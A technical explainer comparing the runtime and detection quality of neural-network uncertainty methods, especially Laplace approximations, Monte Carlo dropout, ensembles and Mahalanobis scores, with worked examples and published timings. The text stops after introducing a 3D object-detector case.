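# The runtime cost of uncertainty methods for neural networks, and when Laplace approximations are slow

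## How uncertainty methods work and what they compute for each input

An uncertainty method for a neural network gives each output a measure of how far a user should trust it. For instance, a classifier for medical scans may return a score with each diagnosis, and a hospital may send every scan with a poor score to a doctor. Researchers have developed dozens of such methods since the early 1990s. The methods differ in how reliably they identify bad outputs, and at least as much in runtime. Some add almost nothing to the time the network already needs, while others multiply it several hundred times. Runtime also varies widely within a single family. Laplace approximations, which derive uncertainty from the shape of the training loss around the trained weights, add almost no runtime according to some papers and are too slow to use according to others. Both descriptions have a basis, because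 the name covers very different computations once the network is in use.

### Forward passes, backward passes and the Jacobian

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. We write f(x, θ) for the d numbers the network outputs on input x when its weights have the values θ, and P for the number of weights. Most networks consist of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights, adds an offset and applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A forward pass is one run through all the layers from input to output. Every prediction requires at least one forward pass, so the forward pass is a natural unit for measuring runtime.

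A backward pass starts from a single number, such as the loss on one training example or the score of one class, and applies the chain rule from the last layer to the first to compute the derivative of that number with respect to every weight. It takes roughly twice the arithmetic of a forward pass, because each layer needs one matrix product for the derivatives of its own weights and another to pass derivatives to the layer before it. It also needs the intermediate values from a preceding forward pass, which must stay in memory until the backward pass uses them.

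For an input x, the Jacobian J(x) is a matrix with one row for each of the d outputs and one column for each of the P weights. The entry in row i and column j is the derivative of output i with respect to weight j. For a ten-class image classifier with 25 million weights, the Jacobian has 250 million entries for a single image, and it differs from image to image. An ordinary backward pass computes one row.

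### Why a network's own confidence can mislead

A classifier outputs one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The largest probability is the softmax confidence. It is the obvious first candidate for an uncertainty score because it requires no computation beyond the usual forward pass.

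Softmax only compares the classes with one another. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski et al., 2021) gives the example of a network trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of a bird. If the bird's features fit "cat" badly and "dog" even worse, softmax gives most of the probability to "cat" rather than splitting it evenly. Low logits of −1 for cat and −4 for dog produce a 95% probability of cat, the same as logits of 4 and 1.

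The survey distinguishes data uncertainty from model uncertainty. Data uncertainty comes from the input, such as a photograph too blurred for anyone to label, and a better model cannot remove it. Model uncertainty comes from gaps in the training data or faults in the model. Softmax probabilities can express data uncertainty, though often with poor calibration, but they do not express model uncertainty, which is the kind that matters in the bird example.

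In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove that ReLU networks become overconfident on inputs far from the training data. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into finitely many regions and acts as a linear function on each. As an input is scaled up, it moves outward along a straight line and eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the logits change at a constant rate, so the gap between the top class and the others grows without limit and the softmax confidence tends to 100%. This holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes share the same linear coefficients in that region, and the three researchers find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition. Dividing all logits by a constant temperature,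 a common fix for overconfidence on ordinary data, only means that the input must be scaled further to reach the same confidence.

The theorem applies only when inputs can grow without bound, so it does not cover images, whose pixel values lie between fixed bounds, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. The evidence for images is empirical. Gawlikowski and colleagues show that a small network trained on handwritten digits assigns high confidence to the wrong digit when the image is rotated by certain angles. Some classifiers do not fail this way. Hein and colleagues also prove in their 2018 paper that radial basis function networks, which score an input by its distance to stored points, approach equal probabilities for all classes far from the training data.

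An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike the training data, such as a bird when the model was trained on cats and dogs, or a sensor reading from an unfamiliar city. Detecting OOD inputs is the most common test of an uncertainty method.

### Methods in common use

Softmax confidence remains the baseline despite its flaws. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) rate other methods by whether they beat it.

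Feature-distance scores use the idea behind radial basis functions. Before its last layer, a classifier turns the input into a vector of a few hundred or a few thousand features. Engineers record where the training examples of each class fall in that feature space, as class centres or as a fitted density, and at run time they measure how far the new vector lies from them. This takes one forward pass and a short distance calculation. If the feature map puts the bird in the same place as the cats, the distance is small and the score is useless. Several versions therefore constrain training so that the features preserve distances between inputs, and Gillis and Trappenberg cite work that found the results sensitive to such choices.

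Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty by leaving dropout on after training. Dropout switches off a random fraction of the network's units at each training step to prevent overfitting, and engineers normally turn it off once training ends. With dropout still on, the same input goes through the network S times with different units switched off, and the spread of the S outputs is the uncertainty estimate. Training needs no extra computation if the network already used dropout. But because all S versions are variations on one trained network, their outputs tend to be too similar, particularly for inputs far from the training data.

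A deep ensemble consists of K networks trained separately from different random starting points. The members mostly agree on familiar inputs, where the training data constrained all of them, but have more freedom to differ on unfamiliar ones. Ensembles commonly have five members, and adding more brings diminishing returns. Gillis and Trappenberg describe ensembles as the de facto gold standard for uncertainty in deep learning. An ensemble requires K times the training and storage of a single network, and K forward passes per input.

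Training ends at one setting of the weights, but many nearby settings would have fitted the data almost as well. The Laplace approximation describes these plausible settings with a Gaussian distribution and measures how much the output varies across them. The mathematics dates to Pierre-Simon Laplace in 1774. David MacKay's *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992) brought it to neural networks, as part of a scheme that put error bars on both the weights and the outputs. A companion paper, *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks* (1992), argued that a classifier should average its output over the plausible weights, which "moderates" the confidence of the single best setting.

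### The Laplace approximation in three steps

The method starts with ordinary training, which finds weights θ₀ by minimising a loss L(θ), usually a sum of errors over the training examples plus a penalty that keeps the weights small. In Bayesian terms, the errors are negative log-probabilities of the training labels and the penalty is the negative logarithm of a prior distribution over weights, so exp(−L(θ)) is proportional to the posterior, the probability of the weights θ given the data. Because the training is standard, the remaining steps also work on a network that someone else trained and published.

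The second step estimates the curvature of the loss at θ₀ and inverts it. At a minimum the slope is zero, so the leading terms of a Taylor expansion are

L(θ) ≈ L(θ₀) + ½ (θ − θ₀)ᵀ H (θ − θ₀),

where H is the Hessian, the P × P matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Put a minus sign in front and exponentiate, and the right-hand side becomes the formula of a Gaussian:

p(θ | data) ≈ N(θ₀, Σ), with Σ = H⁻¹.

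The inverse gives a weight a small variance when the loss rises steeply as the weight changes, because the data then determine the weight precisely, and a large variance when the loss is flat. For example, a curvature of 100 gives a variance of 0.01, and a curvature of 1 gives a variance of 1.

The third step is prediction, which translates the spread in the weights into a spread in the outputs. There are two quite different ways to do this.

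*Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) identifies the Gaussian assumption as the main limit on the method's quality. A Gaussian centred on one trained network describes only networks with similar weights. It leaves out the quite different solutions that another training run would have found, which a deep ensemble captures.

### Why nobody stores the full curvature matrix

The formula is impossible to apply directly to a large network. For a network with 25 million weights, roughly the size of the image classifier ResNet-50, H has 25 million squared, or about 6 × 10¹⁴, entries. Storing them at four bytes each takes about 2,500 terabytes, and the time to invert H grows with the cube of the number of weights.

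Practical versions start by replacing the exact Hessian with a better-behaved relative. The usual choice is the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix,

G = Σₙ J(xₙ)ᵀ Λₙ J(xₙ),

a sum over the training examples xₙ in which Λₙ is the small d × d matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. For common losses it equals the Fisher information matrix, another standard stand-in. Unlike the exact Hessian it can never have negative curvature, which would make nonsense of the variances. The weight penalty adds a constant to its diagonal, and weights on which the training data had no bearing then keep the variance of the prior.

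G is as large as H, so part of it has to be dropped. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the standard software library for the method, reviews what each version keeps.

A diagonal approximation keeps one curvature value for each of the P weights and drops all interactions between weights. MacKay advised against it. Daxberger and colleagues later found it significantly worse than the Kronecker version in a broad comparison on image benchmarks, and they do not recommend it. People still use it because it is simple and takes little memory. For example, *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing* (2025) uses a diagonal Gauss-Newton matrix over all the weights of a network that models the forces between atoms.

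KFAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps the interactions within each layer and drops those between layers. For each layer, it averages two small matrices over the training data: one from the products of the layer's inputs with each other, and one from the products of the gradients at the layer's outputs. The Kronecker product of the two matrices approximates the layer's block of the curvature. It would be exact if the inputs and gradients were independent, but they are not quite. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature block has 10¹² entries, while its two KFAC factors have 2 million entries together. Inversion also takes much less compute, because the inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the two inverses.

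Low-rank Laplace approximations keep the k directions in weight space along which the loss curves most strongly, and use the prior variance in every other direction. They store k vectors of length P, where P is the number of weights. For k = 20 and 25 million weights, that is 500 million numbers.

Last-layer Laplace treats only the final linear layer as uncertain and fixes all other weights at their trained values, so the curvature matrix may be small enough to store in full. With 512 features and ten classes, the layer has 5,120 weights and the matrix has about 26 million entries. The calculation leaves out uncertainty about the features.

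### Offline and online cost

All of this work happens once, before deployment. The sums over training examples require a pass through the training set. The inversion follows, and then a search sets the strength of the prior, which determines the overall width of the Gaussian. Like training, this work can run overnight without making users wait.

Daxberger and colleagues suspect that Laplace approximations are unpopular in large part because people believe computing the Hessian makes them computationally demanding. However, the curvature is computed and stored before the network is deployed. For each input, the method then has to translate uncertainty about the weights into uncertainty about the output, and the runtime per input depends almost entirely on how it does this. *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX* (Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent software package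 that offers the same two options as the earlier library, sampling and linearising.

The form of the stored curvature has some effect on run time. Daxberger and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on images of clothing and predicted with 100 Monte Carlo samples. Prediction over their test sets took 29.5 seconds with a diagonal curvature matrix, 30.6 with KFAC and 62.8 with the full matrix, which is feasible for a network this small. The full matrix took about twice as long as the other two, which is a substantial difference but does not explain hundredfold ones.

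### From uncertain weights to uncertain outputs

Sampled Laplace draws S sets of weights from the Gaussian and runs the network once with each. The mean of the S outputs is the prediction, and their spread is the uncertainty. At prediction time, the computation is like that of Monte Carlo dropout or an ensemble. The error of the average shrinks inversely with the square root of S, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many passes. In practice, most researchers use 10 or 20 samples.

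Linearised Laplace avoids the repeated runs by treating the network as a linear function of its weights near θ₀:

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + J(x) (θ − θ₀).

A linear function of a Gaussian variable is again Gaussian, so the output has mean f(x, θ₀), the ordinary prediction, and covariance

J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ.

In a network with one output and two weights, curvatures of 100 and 1 give the weights variances of 0.01 and 1. A familiar input that depends mostly on the first, well-determined weight might have the Jacobian (2, 0.1), which gives an output variance of 4 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.05. An unfamiliar input that depends mostly on the second weight might have the Jacobian (0.1, 2), which gives a variance of about 4. The network may produce the same output for both inputs, so the Jacobian has to be computed for each input to distinguish them.

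In classification, a final calculation turns the Gaussian over logits into probabilities. For two classes with a logit gap of mean μ and variance s², a standard approximation replaces μ with μ / √(1 + πs²/8). If the gap is 3, as it was for the bird, the variance of 0.05 leaves the confidence at 95%, while the variance of 4 lowers it to 87%. This adjustment, known as MacKay's moderation, takes a handful of operations. Some implementations draw random logits from the Gaussian instead, which also takes little compute because it requires no further run of the network. Sampled Laplace draws weights, so it has to run the network once for each draw.

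Linearising the network and sampling its weights do not always give the same answer. Daxberger and colleagues report that sampling can perform poorly when the curvature is a Gauss-Newton or Fisher matrix. They cite an explanation from Immer and colleagues, who argue that such a matrix describes the linearised network, so running the original, nonlinear network with weights drawn from it mixes two models. Weber and colleagues compared the two methods on a network with 50 hidden units per layer, fitted to a noisy sine wave. They scored predictions by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the predicted range covers the true values without being needlessly wide. Under their most flexible calibration, the full curvature matrix scored 0.51 with linearising and 3.44 with sampling, and a low-rank matrix scored 0.50 and 2.87. With a diagonal matrix, both methods did badly, at about 2.5. For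 the last layer alone the scores were close, 0.45 and 0.54, as expected when the output is linear in the uncertain weights. A toy regression proves little about large classifiers, but it does suggest that sampling does not simply produce the same result with less computation.

### Counting passes

The table gives the online work for one input, with S samples, K ensemble members and d outputs. The entries are for code that computes the Jacobian in the usual way, with one backward pass per row.

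| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Other online work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 1 | 0 | none |
| Feature-distance score | 1 | 0 | distances to class centres, or a density |
| Monte Carlo dropout | S | 0 | spread of S outputs |
| Deep ensemble | K | 0 | spread of K outputs |
| Sampled Laplace, all weights | S | 0 | drawing S weight settings, unless stored in advance |
| Linearised Laplace, all weights | 1 | d | product of the Jacobian with the weight covariance |
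| Last-layer Laplace, linearised | 1 | 0 | a small matrix product on the features |

If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, linearised Laplace over all weights takes the equivalent of about 3 forward passes for a network with one output, 21 for ten outputs and 201 for a hundred. With one output, this is less compute than an ensemble of five needs, but with a hundred it is about ten times what dropout with 20 samples needs. MacKay's networks were small, and the number of outputs hardly mattered. Daxberger and colleagues note that linearising was common for such networks but has since fallen out of favour in deep learning because each input needs its own Jacobian.

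Summary tables in surveys can hide what determines a method's cost. Gillis and Trappenberg class linearised Laplace over the full network among the methods that return a closed-form answer in a single pass, which is correct for forward passes but leaves out the backward passes. Gawlikowski and colleagues list Bayesian methods as a group as needing "several" forward passes and a high computational effort, which describes sampled Laplace well but doesn't fit last-layer Laplace at all. Predicting the cost of a particular system requires knowing how it turns uncertainty in the weights into uncertainty in the outputs, and how many outputs it has.

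A high pass count does not guarantee good OOD detection, either. Gillis and Trappenberg rate deep ensembles as high for OOD detection, Monte Carlo dropout as medium and last-layer Laplace as low, meaning close to or below plain softmax confidence. Among these three, the methods that need more computation rate higher, but feature-distance methods also get the top rating and need only one pass. The ratings are three-level judgements from studies with different networks and datasets, so they are better read as a rough ordering than as measurements.

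### Latency, throughput, memory and detection quality

Pass counts measure the amount of arithmetic, but users experience latency and throughput. Latency is the time between the arrival of one input and the answer to it, which matters in a car that has to brake. Throughput is the number of inputs the system handles per second when many are waiting, which matters to a company that screens a million stored documents overnight.

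Parallel hardware can keep latency low even when a method reduces throughput per chip. Five ensemble members on five chips take almost the same time per input as one network on one chip, but throughput per chip falls to a fifth. Monte Carlo dropout can send S copies of an input through the network as one batch. If a single input leaves most of the chip idle, 20 passes may take much less than 20 times as long as one. This speedup disappears once the chip is busy with other users' inputs. Measured slowdowns for the same method therefore vary with the batch size and the machine.

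Memory also limits these methods. An ensemble stores K sets of weights, while dropout stores one. Linearised Laplace stores one set of weights and the curvature, plus the Jacobian for every input in the batch if the software builds it in full. The Jacobian of the ten-class network above has 250 million entries per image, which take up a gigabyte at four bytes each.

The usual measure of detection quality is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case (here, an OOD input) above a random negative one (an ordinary input). Suppose three OOD inputs receive uncertainty scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four ordinary inputs receive 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The OOD input has the higher score in 11 of the 12 possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing gives an AUROC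 of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a method can make a network less overconfident without making it better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Daxberger and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and tested it on images of letters, clothing and Japanese characters. Last-layer Laplace reduced the network's average confidence on these images from 75% to 67.5%, but AUROC barely changed, from 0.965 to 0.962. An ensemble of five networks reached 0.975.

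AUROC also does not reflect how rare the positive cases are. Suppose a detector, at some threshold, catches 90% of OOD inputs and raises a false alarm on 5% of ordinary ones, which would be a good result on most benchmarks. If one input in a thousand is OOD, 100,000 inputs will produce 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones.

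## Text classifiers: what the common methods cost when timed

Measured times only roughly match the number of forward passes each method needs. Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, timed ten uncertainty scores for one text classifier on an Nvidia L40S GPU. Monte Carlo dropout with 20 passes took 13 times as long as softmax confidence, rather than the expected 20. A feature-distance score took almost four times as long as softmax confidence, though by pass count it should have taken hardly any longer.

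The classifier sorts sentences into easy and hard to read. Khallaf and Sharoff fine-tuned multilingual BERT, a small language model by current standards, on about 6,200 texts in Arabic, English, French, Hindi and Russian. They used five-fold cross-validation, which means they split the texts into five parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four. They then tested the classifier on unfamiliar material, mainly Wikipedia articles and their counterparts in Vikidia, an encyclopedia for children. Some of it was in languages missing from the training data, such as Catalan. The F1 score, an accuracy measure that here gives both classes equal weight, fell from 0.83 in cross-validation to 0.68 on the unfamiliar material.

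Two of the ten scores, softmax confidence and the entropy of the softmax probabilities, come from an ordinary forward pass. With only two classes, they rank sentences identically. Four more scores summarise the same 20 dropout passes. The other four use the feature vector that BERT computes for each sentence. Mahalanobis distance measures how far this vector lies from the training classes. Local outlier factor checks whether it lies in a sparser region than its nearest training examples do. Isolation forest cuts the feature space at random and scores the vector by how few cuts isolate it. A hybrid score combines a sentence's ranks by Mahalanobis distance and softmax confidence.

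The table covers seven of the ten methods. AUROC here is the chance that a wrong prediction gets a higher uncertainty than a correct one, measured on English texts from the original collection. The last two columns give the change in F1, in percentage points, when the classifier declines to classify the 15% of encyclopedia texts with the highest uncertainty.

| Score | Seconds per fold | AUROC, familiar English | F1 gain, unfamiliar English | F1 gain, Catalan |
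|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | 1.34 | 0.55 | −0.52 | −0.12 |
| Isolation forest | 1.35 | 0.73 | −0.53 | −0.20 |
| Softmax confidence | 1.60 | 0.70 | 2.56 | −0.13 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 5.78 | 0.72 | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Hybrid of Mahalanobis and softmax | 5.78 | 0.73 | 1.86 | 0.81 |
| Dropout, averaged top probability | 21.12 | 0.65 | 4.64 | 2.61 |
| Dropout, variance of probabilities | 21.12 | 0.63 | 3.21 | 0.50 |

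### Why 20 passes took 13 times as long

Khallaf and Sharoff do not explain the ratio, but a fixed setup time would account for it. The software has to split the text into tokens and move the data to the GPU only once, however many passes follow. If this setup takes 0.57 seconds and each pass takes 1.03 seconds, one pass takes 1.60 seconds in total and 20 passes take about 21.1. These figures illustrate the explanation but do not test it, because a model with two unknowns can always fit two measurements. The softmax time also varied a good deal between folds, so any ratio based on it is imprecise.

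The 1.34 seconds reported for local outlier factor is harder to trust. The method needs BERT's feature vector, so it requires the same forward pass as softmax confidence, yet it finished sooner. Most likely the code had already stored the features and timed only the outlier calculation. If so, going from raw text to score takes closer to 3 seconds than 1.34, and local outlier factor is slower than softmax confidence.

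### What the extra time bought

On familiar English text, averaging 20 dropout passes did not improve on softmax confidence. Averaged dropout had an AUROC of 0.65 and softmax confidence 0.70, but both varied by about 0.11 between folds, so this is a tie. Only local outlier factor did significantly worse than the best score. The paper reports strong results for both older outlier detectors, but its tables support this only for isolation forest.

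Averaged dropout helped most on unfamiliar text. Declining to classify the most uncertain 15% of the English encyclopedia texts raised F1 by 4.64 points with dropout and 2.56 with softmax confidence. In Catalan, dropout raised F1 by 2.61 points, while softmax confidence lowered it slightly. Isolation forest, which had tied for the best AUROC on familiar English text, slightly lowered F1 in both cases.

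This reversal probably explains why the paper gives two different recommendations. Its abstract favours dropout, while its results section calls Mahalanobis distance the most reliable choice, based on averages over languages and quality measures. For text like the training data, softmax confidence seems good enough: declining to classify 10% of sentences raised F1 from 0.81 to 0.85 with no extra computation. There is a case for dropout on text from new sources, and the extra time is modest on a model this small. Assuming a fold holds a fifth of the texts, a million sentences would take about 20 minutes with softmax confidence and just under five hours with dropout.

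### The Mahalanobis score step by step

The Mahalanobis score of a feature vector h is

min over classes c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c),

where μ_c is the average feature vector of class c in the training data and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ measures each direction against its normal spread. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features with variances of 1 and 0.01. A vector that lies one unit from the class centre along the first feature scores 1, and a vector one unit away along the second scores 100, because training examples almost never stray that far in that direction.

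As with other feature-distance scores, most of the work is offline, including computing and inverting the covariance. For each new input, the software subtracts each class centre from h, multiplies by Σ⁻¹ to compute a distance, and keeps the smallest distance.

The online part requires little computation for BERT. Its feature vector has 768 numbers, so Σ⁻¹ has about 590,000 entries, and computing the distance for two classes takes about 1.2 million multiplications. The forward pass uses about 85 million weights once per token, or 1.7 billion multiplications for a 20-token sentence. The distance should therefore add less than 0.1% to the running time, but the measured time rose from 1.60 seconds to 5.78 seconds.

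One possible explanation is that the timing also included offline work. In five-fold cross-validation, the training set is four times as large as the test set. If each pass over a test fold takes 1.03 seconds, extracting the training features would take 4.1 seconds. Adding the 1.60 seconds for the test fold gives 5.7 seconds, close to the measured 5.78, though this may be a coincidence. The two outlier detectors need the same training features, but their times are too short to include extracting them. If this reading is right, most of the measured time would disappear in deployment, where the class centres and the covariance are computed in advance.

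A cleaner measurement supports the low estimate. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) timed the Mahalanobis calculation on PEGASUS, a model that summarises news articles. Its encoder reads the article and its decoder writes the summary. On an A100 GPU, with 32 documents of 512 tokens in a batch, the encoder took 28.43 milliseconds and the Mahalanobis calculation took 0.52 milliseconds, adding just under 2% to the encoder's time.

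Older timings for image classifiers fall in between. In *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Dadalto, Colombo and colleagues (2023) reported that a forward pass plus the Mahalanobis score took 1.18 times as long as a forward pass alone for ResNet-50, 1.21 times for BiT-S-101, 1.54 times for DenseNet-121 and 2.12 times for the vision transformer ViT-B-16. They call this a naive benchmark and expect that faster implementations exist.

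A naive implementation is slow when there are many classes. These networks distinguish 1,000 classes, and ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so multiplying by Σ⁻¹ separately for every class takes about 4 billion multiplications, as many as the network itself. Expanding the square lets the code multiply h by Σ⁻¹ once and reuse the result for all classes, which takes about 6 million multiplications in total.

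This does not explain the transformer's overhead. The transformer has fewer features and its forward pass takes more compute, so its relative overhead should be smaller. The number of layers may matter more. Dadalto and colleagues also timed their own method, which compares features with class averages at every block of the network. Its times nearly match the Mahalanobis times on all four networks (1.15 on ResNet-50 and 2.15 on the transformer). It reads features at 15 points in the transformer but only six in ResNet-50. The Mahalanobis timing may also have covered all of these points, even though the accuracy comparison used only the features just before the last layer.

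The extra time did not reliably improve detection. The Mahalanobis score added only 18% to the running time on ResNet-50, but it detected unfamiliar images less well than softmax confidence. Averaged over four sets of such images, its AUROC was 0.64 on ResNet-50 and 0.88 on the transformer, while softmax confidence scored 0.83 on both.

### AP-OOD: a slower score that prevents wasted work

A text model produces one feature vector per token, and the usual Mahalanobis score for text first averages them. Hofmann and colleagues show how averaging can fail. Suppose ordinary documents have one token near (1, 1) and another near (−1, −1), while unfamiliar documents have tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds average to (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

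Their method, AP-OOD, starts by rewriting the Mahalanobis distance as a sum over directions w_j in feature space:

Σ_j (w_jᵀ z̄ − w_jᵀ μ)²,

where z̄ is the average over the document's tokens and μ the average over the training documents. It then replaces both plain averages with weighted ones. For each direction, tokens that point strongly along w_j receive more weight, so a few unusual tokens can affect the score without being diluted by hundreds of normal ones. Training on ordinary documents sets the directions, while the summarisation model stays fixed. When all tokens receive equal weight and there are as many directions as features, the formula reduces to the Mahalanobis distance.

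Because AP-OOD applies every direction to every token, it performs several hundred times as many multiplications as the Mahalanobis score here. It took only about 13 times as long, at 6.58 milliseconds per batch, presumably because the smaller Mahalanobis calculation leaves most of the GPU idle. AP-OOD adds 23% to the encoder's runtime.

Across four sources of unfamiliar documents, the mean AUROC for detecting them rose from 0.88 with the Mahalanobis score to 0.99. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary documents, the share of unfamiliar ones wrongly accepted fell from 40% to 5%. The gain was much smaller on English-to-French translation, where AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.75.

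The 23% increase in encoding time is small compared with the time spent writing the summaries, which took 34.9 seconds per batch, more than a thousand times as long as reading the articles. AP-OOD scores the encoder's output, so a system can reject a document before it starts to write. If writing time is proportional to the number of documents, the detector saves as much time as it adds when it rejects about one document in 5,000. Hofmann and colleagues also put the encoder at roughly 10% of total inference time, which is hard to reconcile with these figures, but even then AP-OOD would add only about 2% to the total. Perplexity, a common alternative that measures how improbable a summary is under the model that wrote it, can be computed only after the summary is written, and its mean AUROC was just 0.64.

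### A check on images: the YOLO11 driving detector

Softmax confidence was hard to beat on familiar text. In *Increasing Trustworthiness of Edge AI by Adding Uncertainty Estimation to Object Detection*, a diploma thesis at TU Wien, Hofstätter (2025) found that an object detector's own confidence was also hard to beat on unfamiliar road scenes. The detector was YOLO11n, a small model that finds cars, pedestrians and other objects in camera images. Hofstätter trained it on street scenes in mostly clear weather and tested it on four other datasets, including scenes with artificial fog and rain.

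The plain detector's uncertainty was one minus its highest class probability. Hofstätter compared this with an ensemble of three classification heads, with 15 dropout passes through a single head, and with an "evidential" head that has one extra output, trained to estimate how much evidence supports the class probabilities. All versions ran the rest of the network once per image. AUROC again measures how well the uncertainty separates wrong detections from correct ones.

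| Version | Images per second, A100 GPU | Images per second, CPU | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain detector | 715 | 21 | 0.901 |
| Evidential head | 718 | 19 | 0.897 |
| Three-head ensemble | 518 | 16 | 0.827 |
| Dropout, 15 passes | 213 | under 7 | 0.824 |

The CPU figures come from netidee's *Final Evaluation and Conclusion* (2025), a web summary of the thesis. The plain detector had the best AUROC and was fastest on the CPU. On the GPU, it tied for fastest with the evidential head, whose lead of three images per second is well within the noise.

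Repeating only the head saves time. On the GPU, the plain detector takes 1.40 milliseconds per image, the ensemble 1.93 and dropout 4.69. Each of the ensemble's two extra heads therefore adds 0.27 milliseconds, and each of the 14 extra dropout passes adds 0.23, about a sixth of the plain detector's time per image. As a result, 15 passes slowed the detector by a factor of 3.4 rather than 15.

The poor AUROC of the two sampling methods, the ensemble and dropout, may come partly from their score, which Hofstätter changed along with the sampling. YOLO11 gives each of its 80 classes an independent probability, and the plain detector's score uses these directly. For the ensemble and dropout, Hofstätter put the raw class scores through a softmax and took the entropy of the averaged result. Softmax can make a box with weak evidence for every class look certain, as with the bird classified as a cat.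 A fairer test would score all the versions by one minus the highest averaged probability. Still, anyone choosing among the four as built has no reason to use the slower ones.

### BatchEnsemble: sharing weights to save memory

Hofstätter's ensemble takes little extra compute because its members share everything except the head. BatchEnsemble instead lets members differ throughout the network while sharing nearly all the weights. In each layer, all members share a weight matrix W, and member k has its own small vectors r_k, s_k and b_k. The layer multiplies its input elementwise by r_k, applies W, multiplies the result elementwise by s_k and adds the offset b_k. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each extra member adds 3,000 parameters, compared with about a million in a deep ensemble.

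Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, compared ten-member ensembles on tabular and time-series data. For a small network that predicts incomes from census data, BatchEnsemble had 7,584 parameters and the deep ensemble had 46,100. BatchEnsemble's uncertainty estimates were about as good overall as the deep ensemble's, and better than dropout's. In one test, they withheld housing records with extreme values from training and then predicted prices for them. Both kinds of ensemble had an error of about 0.18, compared with about 0.54 for dropout and a single network. Disagreement among members, which a detector would use, rose much less for BatchEnsemble (from 0.001 to 0.073) than for the deep ensemble (from 0.001 to 0.386).

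The saving is mainly in memory. With ten members, ten versions of each input still have to be multiplied by W, so the number of multiplications stays close to that of ten networks. Blørstad and colleagues do report shorter training and inference times than for a deep ensemble, which is plausible because a GPU handles one large matrix product more efficiently than ten small ones. Most of that advantage should disappear on a GPU that is already busy.

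It is also unclear how far BatchEnsemble's quality carries over to images. Blørstad and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zamyatin and colleagues in which it did clearly worse than deep ensembles on image classification. They suspect that ensemble members cannot differ enough in convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights across the image, but admit that this does not explain a similar failure in an ordinary feed-forward network. Their own tests suggest that member-specific vectors are needed in almost every layer. In a ten-layer network, results were significantly worse when fewer than eight layers had them.

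### How to read a timing table

Published times for the Mahalanobis score differ widely, even for the same calculation. The last column gives each time as a multiple of the time for one forward pass.

| Model | Published time | Forward pass included? | Total, in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT, Khallaf and Sharoff | 5.78 s | unclear | 3.6 if included, 4.6 if not |
| ResNet-50, Dadalto and colleagues | 1.18 (relative) | yes | 1.18 |
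| ViT-B-16, Dadalto and colleagues | 2.12 (relative) | yes | 2.12 |
| PEGASUS encoder, Hofmann and colleagues | 0.52 ms | no | 1.02 |

Before comparing two times, a reader needs to know whether each includes the forward pass. A score that takes 0.52 milliseconds adds about 2% to the time of a 28-millisecond encoder, but it would add more than a third to the 1.40 milliseconds YOLO11n needs for an image. Similarly, AP-OOD adds 23% to the time for reading an article, but about 0.02% to the time for reading it and writing the summary. A reader also needs to check whether the times include offline work, particularly in cross-validation, where the code may refit the detector for every fold.

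Relative slowdowns vary less between machines than times in seconds do. YOLO11n ran 34 times faster on the GPU than on the CPU, but dropout slowed it a little more than threefold on both. Relative slowdowns can still change with batch size and input length. For dropout, a table should also state whether the passes ran one after another or as a single batch. PEGASUS's encoder time grows with the square of the document length, while AP-OOD's time grows linearly, so the 23% overhead at 512 tokens would be lower for longer documents.

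Small differences in measured speed often don't show that one method is faster than another. The plain YOLO11 detector ran at 552 to 850 images per second depending on the dataset, probably because larger images take longer to resize before they reach the network. Hofmann and colleagues measured more carefully than most. They ran five batches to warm up the GPU, excluded data loading and averaged over the next ten batches. The standard deviation of their Mahalanobis time was still 0.15 milliseconds, more than a quarter of the 0.52-millisecond average.

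## A 3D object detector: Laplace with one backward pass per output

Linearised Laplace can be far slower than any of the methods timed so far. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection*, applied it to a detector that finds cars and pedestrians in laser scans of the road. It took 10.6 seconds per scan, about as long as 200 forward passes. Their own sampling method, MC-GLM, took 0.54 seconds.

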